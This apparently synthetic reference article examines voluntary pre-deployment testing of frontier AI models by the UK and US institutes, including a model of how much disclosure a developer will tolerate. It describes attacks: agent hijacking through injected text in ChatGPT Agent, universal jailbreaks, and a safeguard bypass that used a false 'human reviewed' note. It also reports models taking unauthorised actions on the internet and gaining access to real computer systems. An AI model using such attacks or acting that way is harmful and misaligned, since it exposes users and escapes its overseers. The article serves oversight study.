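# Independence and Cooperative Access in Voluntary AI Testing

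## Government AI testing institutes and the access they depend on

A government AI testing institute is a public body that evaluates advanced AI models, mostly for dangers to national security and public safety, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a US centre that has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both want to examine models before public release. This pre-deployment access is voluntary in both countries, so a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind may lawfully refuse or withdraw it. Outside evaluators (non-government organisations such as METR and Apollo Research) also test models with developers' consent.

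The developers whose products an institute judges also decide whether it sees those products in time. Some observers conclude that an institute has to stay on good terms with developers to learn anything, while others conclude that its favorable findings deserve little trust.

### The institutes and their legal position

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described a wide range of harms AI might cause, including malicious use, threats to international security, and the concentration of unaccountable power in a few hands. By the Seoul summit of May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It became the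 AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

AISI is not a regulator. It has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Changing that would take legislation. In August 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, claimed that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model (the most capable ones) from a Western company and that only the US could match that, Sandle reports in *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*. Three months later, members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee were more worried. Their *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called AISI's work invaluable but warned that a developer that cooperates only by choice may still hold back a new model until its launch, keep quiet about an incident,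 or do nothing when AISI disputes its view of a model's safety.

Ministers may gain powers before AISI does. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), who criticises the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as granting very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and sanction those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a milder account, in which the government would learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, has sought amendments on statutory powers for AISI itself, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

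The American institute began with fewer resources. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, and it became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) recalls his roughly nine months as one of the institute's first employees. Congress never authorised or funded the institute, so it relied on what he calls "couch change" from the Commerce budget and stayed very small. Reich, a political philosopher, cost the government nothing because Stanford University kept paying him under a law that lets outside bodies cover the cost of federal staff.

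In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In a statement reproduced in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, his department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Despite the new rhetoric, the centre went on testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks much as before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It took its present name in autumn 2026, after President Trump had begun calling the technology "super intelligence".

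NIST's official description of CAISSI, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the task of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, but includes no power to demand a model. In May 2026 the centre lacked permanent legal standing because no bill to write it into law had passed. A month later, Executive Order 14409 added a second voluntary track, which is classified and covers cyber capabilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu criticises this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) because no outsider can catch a mistake.

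### How the agreements came about

In 2023 the White House negotiated with the heads of leading AI companies, who promised to give the government voluntary access to their newest models before release. Harris's institute was to design and run the tests. At Bletchley that November, developers and governments backed international pre-release testing, again as a political commitment without legal force. Peter Kyle, later the UK's technology secretary, said that a Labour government would work to make the companies' commitments mandatory. The commitments remain voluntary, a complaint of ControlAI, a campaign group that wants AISI to become a regulator.

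The US institute turned promises into signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to Reich, the detailed agreements governed how the institute would access a model and when the parties would share information about the tests. He knew of no company that had left the arrangement by March 2025, two months into the Trump administration. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. At the same time, Microsoft reached an agreement with Britain's AISI that also covers research on how conversational AI behaves with users in sensitive situations.

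NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* discloses some terms of the American agreements. They cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. They also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. CAISI renegotiated the older agreements so that they would follow the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

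The announcement does not list the clauses that changed. It also omits how long before a launch the developer must supply the model, whether the developer may review or block a report, what it must do about a flaw, and how either party can end the arrangement. A tester's independence depends largely on such clauses, so outsiders have to judge it from the parties' conduct.

### The course of a pre-deployment test

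Once an agreement is in place, the developer supplies a model, which may differ from the version customers will get. Commercial models have safeguards, a mixture of training and filters that makes them refuse dangerous requests, and NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The developer may also still be changing the model during testing, in which case the institute tests a version that is similar but not identical to the product.

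NIST gives no standard length for a CAISI test. The executive order of June 2026 asks developers participating in its own classified scheme to make a covered model available to the government for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners" receive it. A short window favours tests that a computer can run and score over slow work by human specialists.

The tests concentrate on a few severe dangers. AISI's first published exercise, in April 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and models' ability to act autonomously. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent American test, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI. The questions are realistic, and either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner might ask them. They help to measure "uplift", the assistance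 a model gives beyond what the user already knows. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time; the best was right about 67% of the time. When a model recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered anyway. Scale keeps the data private because a high score would mean little if a model had seen the questions in training.

AISI then reports its findings to companies, which use them to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In the US, the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security specialists, also gives regular feedback. The public terms don't oblige developers to act on the findings or feedback.

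Testing does not always lead to a public report. AISI's April 2024 results covered models that anyone could already use, and the US and UK institutes later announced a joint test of a model before deployment. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased, but the public knows little about those beyond the total number. Even a favourable report supports only narrow conclusions. Reich recalls that staff took pains to deny that they were a "safety certification agency", because they ran a few tests for a few specific risks and made no judgement about a model's ordinary uses.

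### Levels of access

How much an institute can find depends on the access the developer gives it. The minimum is the public interface, the same chat window or programming connection that customers use. Through it, a tester can attack the safeguards as a criminal would and see what gets through. But when a model refuses to describe the synthesis of a toxin, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The difference matters if somebody later finds a way around the refusal. Testers can find out which is true by using a version of the model without safeguards.

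Reasoning traces, the working notes that many current models write on the way to an answer, partly show how a model reached that answer. A correct answer can come from skill, from memory of the test question, or from exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and the trace sometimes shows which. It may also show that the model guessed it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour less reliable evidence of how it behaves outside tests. However, traces are weaker evidence than they seem, because what a model writes need not match what produced the answer.

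Testers can learn things from a developer's internal documents that they can't learn by querying the model. With test results, training records and incident logs, they can check whether the company already knew of a flaw, whether the safeguards it advertises are running, and whether the model being tested is the one about to go on sale.

The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. An institute that holds them can train the model further to draw out hidden abilities, study its internal computations, and run every test on its own machines. Without them, test questions normally pass through the developer's computers, which is a problem for any test that depends on secrecy. Developers have good reason to refuse to share weights, because a leak can't be undone. The problem doesn't arise when a company publishes its weights, as the Chinese firm Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026,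 and CAISI assessed that model.

Of these forms of access, the May 2026 announcement mentions only models with weakened safeguards, not traces, documents or weights. Because no law requires developers to provide access beyond the public interface, they can withdraw it. Deeper access therefore improves an institute's tests but also makes the institute more dependent on the developer.

### What independence may cost

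A tester is independent if it can choose its tests, reach its own conclusions and publish them. Suppose an institute discovers, two weeks before a launch, that a short scripted conversation gets past a model's safeguards. If it tells only the developer, the developer fixes the flaw and submits its next model early. If it publishes the finding, the launch suffers and a competitor that never submitted its model gains. The developer, which has no legal obligation to return, then withholds its next and more capable model, and the government knows no more about that model than any customer does.

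Results support the case for cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests. Companies can fix such vulnerabilities before an attacker finds them, whether or not anyone publishes a report. In ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, goes further and argues that testing for national security has to be collaborative because it depends on expertise that only the institutes and their partner agencies have. She speaks for a company whose models are being tested, but her point about expertise also applies to developers, who know their own models better than any outside tester does.

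An institute that depends on developers for access may routinely avoid conflict with them, even if its managers never lie. They may drop a test that always causes trouble, soften a heading, or hold a report until the developer has fixed the problem and the findings are out of date. This is a form of capture, in which a public body comes to favour the interests of the firms it examines, and it can happen without bad faith. Once outsiders suspect that an institute could not publish bad news without risking its access, they learn little from its good news, though the developer can still mention that a government tested the model. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the UK approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems are safe, and called for statutory powers in place of voluntary access.

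Both arguments start from the developer's ability to withdraw from testing, but they differ over how easily it can do so. That depends on the tester's leverage, meaning anything that would leave the developer worse off for refusing or obstructing a tester. The plainest example is a statute. A company that sells to governments, or that needs the public to believe its safety claims, may also have reasons to keep giving a tester access after a harsh report. If those reasons are strong, an institute can publish and keep its access; otherwise it has to give up one or the other. Experience is an uneven guide here because the public tends to hear when a developer shuts out a tester, but not when a tester leaves something out of a report.

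An institute's independence from developers is separate from its independence from its own government. CAISSI evaluates the systems of American companies, but its mandate also makes it industry's main contact in government and asks it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A centre that exists by ministerial direction rather than statute is poorly placed to resist government pressure if those tasks conflict.

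Shortly before the May 2026 agreements, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his post as the centre's director after four days. White House officials were uneasy about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in open dispute, according to press reports relayed by Tom's Hardware. His removal looks more like control by the government of the day than a defence of the centre against a developer's influence, because he had already given up the obvious financial interest, his Anthropic shares, to take the job, and the officials' concern arose during that dispute.

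AISI's access to models can also depend on the US government. In September 2026 its access to new models was reportedly interrupted for 17 days at the request of the White House. After testing resumed, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quoted Narayan as saying that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law compelling developers to open their models to testing would strengthen AISI's position with the companies. It would do less to prevent interruptions requested by the White House, since most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction.

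## Why developers cooperate, and how confrontation could end it

No law obliges OpenAI or Anthropic to show a government tester an unreleased model, but both have done so since 2024. The AI Security Institute published joint British and American pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 a month later. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day in September, make the developers' case for cooperation. Both explain what the company gained from such work and describe specific flaws that the institutes found.

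The companies chose which flaws to describe and had already fixed most of them. NIST credited its centre's work with "concrete security improvements" but sent readers to the companies' posts for the details. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did the same. All four accounts come from parties to the arrangement, and each party has a reason to present it as a success.

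### What each side gains

By cooperating with governments, a developer gains knowledge it lacks. Anthropic says that governments bring deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system, and how). Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because much of the physics and engineering is secret and a private company can't easily judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb. The company worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes the resulting classifier, a program that flags dangerous conversations, which the company now runs on traffic to its Claude models. Anthropic's early data suggested that the classifier worked well on real conversations, and the company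 planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The second gain is early warning, since a developer would rather hear of a flaw in its safeguards from a government tester than from a criminal or a newspaper. AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined, but Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests, took them minutes on earlier models and several hours on later ones. Joint testing probably contributed to that improvement, though the developers were also working on their safeguards on their own.

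Cooperation also gives a company credibility. OpenAI lists increased adoption of AI among the results of the joint work and says that outside expert analysis "builds accountability and trust". The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they are free of conflicts of interest and choose for themselves which risks to examine. The science is too young for certification, according to the same post, but few customers will ask what a government's tests covered.

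Developers may also gain politically from cooperating. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a single national regime for frontier safety, with testing led by the federal government, and for strengthening CAISI for that purpose. A company that would rather deal with one federal tester than with many state laws has an interest in that tester's success.

Cooperation gives the institutes access to models that they could otherwise examine only after public release. AISI says its work with developers is meant to improve the government's understanding of AI's risks and help the companies strengthen their systems. When its American counterpart signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST said that the two institutes would together suggest safety improvements to the companies. Chris Fall, CAISI's director in May 2026, said that the centre's new agreements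 that month would help it work on a larger scale, according to ITPro.

AISI says it needs much more than a copy of the model to test it well. In its 2024 post, it asks for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests, and for the means to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further. It also asks for regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best, and for the company's own test results so that it can check its figures against them. A statute could compel a company to hand over a model and perhaps its documents, but it could less easily compel an engineer to volunteer which part of the system worries her. This is the best argument for cooperation, and it would still apply if AISI gained legal powers.

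### Flaws that joint testing found

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. With help from ChatGPT Agent itself, the team found two new security vulnerabilities. They at first thought these were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections, but then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which text that the agent reads contains instructions that redirect it. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's report.

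CAISI had early access, which OpenAI says helped the team understand how the product's parts fitted together. But the team attacked the released version, which paying customers could also use. A capable tester without an agreement might have found the same flaws, perhaps later.

AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards depended much more on the company's help. It began in May 2025 and ran through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning traces of the models that monitor for dangerous conversations. OpenAI switched off individual protections so that the testers could probe the rest, and stopped its enforcement system from banning their accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would break a prototype,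 OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports this way. Some concerned errors in OpenAI's configuration of the product that let users enter or extract harmful material without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the configuration and used AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitors. By the end, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. A universal attack on the full system now required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would trigger so many alerts that OpenAI would probably ban their account before they finished.

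OpenAI adds that real attackers would have found some of these failures much harder to reach, since they can't read the monitor's reasoning or keep using a banned account. The testers' access let a small team find in weeks what might have taken outsiders far longer. But if some of the flaws were nearly out of reach without that access, a count of vulnerability reports overstates the danger to the public.

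The third example comes from Anthropic, which gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its models against jailbreaks. The testers found that the classifier let a message through if it carried a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this weakness. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a form the filters didn't recognise. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack rather than patching only that jailbreak.

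The testers had models with every level of protection, from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an undefended model and then refine it against stronger defences. They also had documents describing the safeguards, a list of known vulnerabilities, and the classifier's score for each attempt. Anthropic doesn't say which kind of access exposed which flaw, but such scores would speed up the search for a message that gets past the safeguards.

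None of these accounts shows how many of the flaws would have been found anyway. OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report bugs. But the classifier and biosecurity work relied on things that no customer has.

### What a harsh report could cost

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's operating model centers on keeping its access to models before deployment. A refusal therefore hurts the institute immediately, while the developer loses only the benefits described above. A developer can also restrict testing without refusing outright. AISI's 2024 post divides its tests into tiers. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including the report, while thorough expert attacks and studies with human volunteers can take several weeks. A developer annoyed by last spring's report could deliver the next model ten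 days before launch, send fewer documents and answer emails slowly. The agreement would still stand, but AISI would have time only for the automated tests.

Such a change would be hard for outsiders to notice because so much of the exchange is informal. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a September 2026 letter that the institute was in "daily conversation" with developers including Anthropic. In the same letter, he explained why the institute had not received one of Anthropic's models.

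The following model, devised for this reference, illustrates how harsh a tester can be before a developer prefers to stay away. Its numbers are invented, in arbitrary units, and serve only to show how the considerations fit together.

A developer is deciding whether to submit its next model. The model has six quantities:

- B is what the developer gains by cooperating: expertise, early warning, credibility and political goodwill, less the cost of staff time and delay.
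- R is what it costs the developer to refuse.
- p is the chance that the AI model has a serious flaw.
- L is the developer's loss if the tester publishes an adverse finding.
- c is the tester's disclosure rate with cooperation, meaning the probability that it finds and publishes a serious flaw if there is one.
- d is its disclosure rate without cooperation, when it has to make do with the released product.

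If the developer cooperates, it can expect B − pcL. If it refuses, it pays R and still risks exposure after release, so it can expect −R − pdL. It cooperates if

B − pcL ≥ −R − pdL

Solving for c gives the highest disclosure rate that the developer will tolerate:

c* = d + (B + R) / (pL)

The result can't exceed 1, because c is a probability. Suppose one AI model in five has a serious flaw, the developer would lose 100 from publication, and cooperation is worth 2. Suppose also that refusing carries no penalty and the tester can't discover anything by itself. Then pL is 20 and c* is 2/20, or 0.1. The table shows what happens when one or two of these assumptions change.

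| Case | p | L | B | R | d | c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Refusing has a cost | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Refusing has a cost, and the tester can test without permission | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Adverse findings do half the damage | 0.2 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the starting case, 20 of 100 AI models would have serious flaws, and a tester could publish findings on two of them and keep its access. If the developer expected the tester to publish findings on four, it would refuse access, and the tester would publish none. Supporters of cooperation warn of this outcome. Critics object that even when the tester keeps its access, the public never learns about the flaws in the other 18 models.

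The tester may have found many of those 18 and told the developer privately. The disclosure rate is the share of flaws that the tester finds multiplied by the share of those that it publishes. Under a ceiling of 0.1, a tester that finds half of the flaws can publish one in five of its discoveries. If the developer then grants deeper access and the tester finds 80%, it can publish only one in eight. Because deeper access doesn't raise the ceiling, it leads to more private repairs, which is good for users, but the tester also leaves a growing share of what it knows out of its reports.

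### Which safeguards would help

Testing released models without permission raises d, and the ceiling rises by the same amount. A developer gains less by refusing if the tester can buy a subscription and find the flaw anyway. Pressure from customers, investors or the government raises R. In the table, an R of 6 and a d of 0.3 each add 0.3 to the ceiling, but the effect of R shrinks as the stakes grow. If an adverse finding cost 400 instead of 100, an R of 6 would add only 0.075, while a d of 0.3 would still add 0.3. Outside pressure therefore has to grow with the damage a bad report can do to have the same effect.

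An access contract can change several terms at once. Giving the developer time to repair a flaw before publication lowers L, because a report about a repaired flaw does less harm. A penalty for breaking the contract raises R. Legal protection for shared information mainly raises B, by making secrets less risky to hand over. It may also lower L if it keeps the tester's findings out of lawsuits.

Having several testers could raise or lower the ceiling. One that tests without permission raises d for all of them. But if a developer can drop a strict institute and advertise a lenient one's approval instead, it loses very little by refusing the strict one, and R falls. Compulsory testing amounts to a very large R. With B at 2 and d at 0, an R of 18 is enough to bring the ceiling to 1, which lets the tester publish everything it finds.

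More capable AI models may be more likely to have serious flaws, and those flaws may do more harm. If so, p and L would both rise in the model and the ceiling would fall, so developers would tolerate the least publicity about the AI models that most need examining. If p doubles to 0.4 in the starting case, c* drops to 0.05.

### Where the model fails

The calculation assumes that the developer knows only the average chance of a flaw, but developers usually know more because they have tested the model for months. If the developer is sure that a serious flaw exists, p is 1, and the ceiling in the starting case falls to 0.02. If it is sure that there is none, it has nothing to lose and will welcome any tester. Developers would then submit their sound models and hold back their flawed ones, and the institute's good results would reflect which models it received more than the state of the industry.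 If the public understood this and learned of a refusal, it would take the refusal as bad news, which would raise R.

The model also treats B as fixed, although part of it depends on c. Suppose B is 2 plus 10 times c, because a stricter tester's approval impresses customers more. The ceiling in the starting case then doubles to 0.2. If the multiplier were 20 or more, the extra credibility would outweigh the extra risk at every rate, and the developer would tolerate complete disclosure. The cooperative side tends to assume that customers don't care how strict the tester is, and its critics tend to assume that they care a good deal, but nobody appears to have measured it.

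The opposite is also possible. Engineers who expect their mistakes to appear in a government report may say less at the weekly meeting, in which case the technical part of B would shrink as c rose.

Finally, the developer in the model chooses only once, and for its own reasons, whether to cooperate or refuse. Real developers face this choice again every few months, when they have a new AI system to test, and they can cooperate half-heartedly. A foreign government may also ask them to avoid a tester they have no objection to themselves.

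### Trust in nursing-home inspection

The cooperative side makes a prediction about how people respond to inspectors, which social scientists have studied in other fields. Braithwaite and Makkai (1994) asked in *Trust and Compliance* whether firms take advantage of inspectors who trust them or repay the trust. They combined the Australian government's 1987 inspections of 410 nursing homes with interviews of the homes' directors. They found that compliance with quality-of-care standards improved after inspections in which managers believed the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy.

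The study belonged to a larger project with unusually good data. In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) report that they collected data in two waves and that 96% of the chief executives they approached in Australia agreed to an interview. Different raters of the same home agreed closely, with reliabilities from .93 to .96, and the government's compliance ratings correlated at .88 with the homes' own. These figures make it less likely that the homes in the trust study only seemed to improve because friendly inspectors rated them generously.

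They don't establish what caused the improvement, because the researchers ran no randomised trial and inspectors were more distrustful of homes that deserved it. A home might have attracted suspicion and failed to improve because it was badly run, in which case the suspicion did no harm. *Why openness with health inspectors pays* (1994), a companion study of the same 410 homes, reports that openness with inspectors was a hallmark of good homes and secrecy of bad ones, and also that a free flow of information helped inspection to improve care. The second claim matters for AI testing, but it is harder to prove because the more open homes also tended to be the better ones.

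Research on other authorities mostly finds that trust matters. Murphy, in *‘Trust me, I’m the taxman’*, surveyed 2,301 Australians accused of tax avoidance and argues that threats can produce the opposite of the behaviour an authority wants. *Managing in the Regulatory Thicket*, a study of nursing homes in the United States, links better service to managers who regard regulation as legitimate, which includes believing that it is fair and that inspectors are effective. But Braithwaite and Braithwaite, in *An Evolving Compliance Model for Tax Enforcement*, describe mixed findings. Deterrence has worked modestly in occupational health and safety, a more communal style of self-regulation has improved compliance in nuclear safety, and the effect of tougher deterrence is unclear in some other fields.

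Unlike AISI, all these authorities had powers. A nursing home could not end its inspections by declining to take part, so the Australian research measured how well homes behaved once inspectors were inside. It could not show whether harsh treatment would have led homes to keep inspectors out. In the strategy that Braithwaite and Makkai draw from this research, inspectors begin with dialogue and trust, and move to punishment if the firm abuses that trust. A testing institute with voluntary access can begin the same way, but if a developer abuses its trust, the institute cannot punish the developer itself and must hope that ministers, customers or the press will.

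Some of the finding probably carries over to AI testing. Engineers are likely to respond better to testers who assume good faith, and OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent fits that kind of working relationship. But inspectors who treated managers as trustworthy still had to assess the homes against the government's standards, and the study doesn't support leaving failures out of the record. An institute could treat developers the same way, avoiding surprises and giving their objections a fair hearing, and still publish adverse findings.

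Enforcement powers do not guarantee that inspectors will be firm. Braithwaite and colleagues describe an American nursing home with rats, untrained staff and a month of missing medication records. The inspectors thought it probably ought to close, but they let it off lightly because a lawyer for the industry had recently given them a gruelling time over another case and they did not want to go through that again.

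## When access was withheld: the record from 2023 to 2026

If the argument for caution is right, we would expect developers to shut out a tester that has embarrassed them. AISI's record is the best test of this, because it has tested models from most of the leading Western developers, has published unfavourable results about some of them, and has not had access to at least one important model. Between 2023 and October 2026 there were five known episodes in which a model reached AISI late or not at all, or in which the US government ordered or asked a company to keep models from foreigners. Only one of the five involved a company withholding a model soon after AISI had published something unfavourable about that company.

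### Late models in 2024 and 2025

In April 2024, five months after the leading developers at Bletchley had backed pre-release testing, Politico reported that most of them had yet to give the UK that access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told it that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had provided pre-release access by June. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was uncertain whether it had shared any before launch. By December, AISI had published its pre-deployment tests of OpenAI's o1.

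The developers had no bad reports to retaliate against, because AISI did not publish its first model test results until May 2024, and those covered models that were already publicly available. Haven lists obstacles that suggest more ordinary reasons for the delay. Companies needed a secure way to share models with a growing number of government institutes without exposing trade secrets, and they had to fit the testing into their launch schedules. Haven was writing about the new American agreements, but the same obstacles existed in Britain.

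The 2025 dispute concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model in March and published its safety documentation weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at the Seoul summit the year before. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI had been among the model's testers, but Time magazine reported that AISI received the model only after the public did. The dispute did not involve any adverse AISI finding about Google. Google was racing its competitors to release models that spring, and my guess is that this may be the whole explanation.

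### The American order of June 2026

The next interruption came on 12 June 2026, when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The two are versions of the same technology. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* explains that Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while selected partners received Mythos 5 without some of those safeguards.

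The order came after the US government discovered a jailbreak, and Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of a Financial Times report. Anthropic publicly objected, saying that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, and that this order did not meet that standard. The US government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

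AISI had tested both models before their release, and the order came too late to prevent that. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with pre-release access to them. The order's wording covered foreigners, including AISI's British staff, so it could have stopped further work on the models.

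That early access is evidence that Anthropic did not retaliate against AISI for publishing an alarming result. In April AISI had published an evaluation of Mythos Preview, the first model in the series. It reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic still gave AISI the next two models before launch. Anthropic may not have minded the result much, since it also advertised how capable the model was.

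The White House then began to intervene before release as well. In late June, two of its offices (the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy) asked OpenAI to offer the forthcoming GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. CNBC later reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of partners who could use their most sensitive models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

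### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported this about a week later. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the FT's claim that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The Gemini dispute makes that claim doubtful. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes a narrower claim, that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. That could be true only from mid-2024 onwards.

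Only approved members of Project Glasswing, an industry group that Anthropic formed around the first Mythos model, could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said it was coordinating with the US government to add partners in the US and abroad. Anthropic didn't publicly explain why AISI had no access.

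AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave its explanation in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). Relations between the two men were strained, and in a letter of 7 September Byrne complained that AISI had left the committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months and had then proposed a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

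On this account, Anthropic treated AISI like every other foreign organisation. But Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners, and AISI had tested that model before release, so a limit on who could use Mythos 5.1 need not have excluded a government tester. The letter also leaves open who had decided on the limit. And de Zoete had a reason to avoid blaming Anthropic, because he wanted to test its next model.

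He also stressed the access AISI still had. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and its "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models" that marked jumps in capability across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had gone further in August, claiming that AISI had near-complete access.

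### Was it retaliation?

In August, AISI had reported that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic replied that the model's safety restrictions had been deliberately removed and its internet access switched on for the test, and said it would investigate and do further work with independent evaluators. Within weeks it had released the next Mythos model without AISI's involvement. *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, gives the events in this order and presents the timing as striking, but doesn't allege retaliation. The Next Web also mentions the August findings alongside the refusal without alleging retaliation.

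Shutting out AISI would have done little to keep the damaging story quiet, because Anthropic had told much of it itself. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it planned to have the outside evaluator METR conduct an independent review. Anthropic did have a possible motive for shutting out AISI. According to Minval Politika, it was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, which would give it more to lose than usual from another damaging report.

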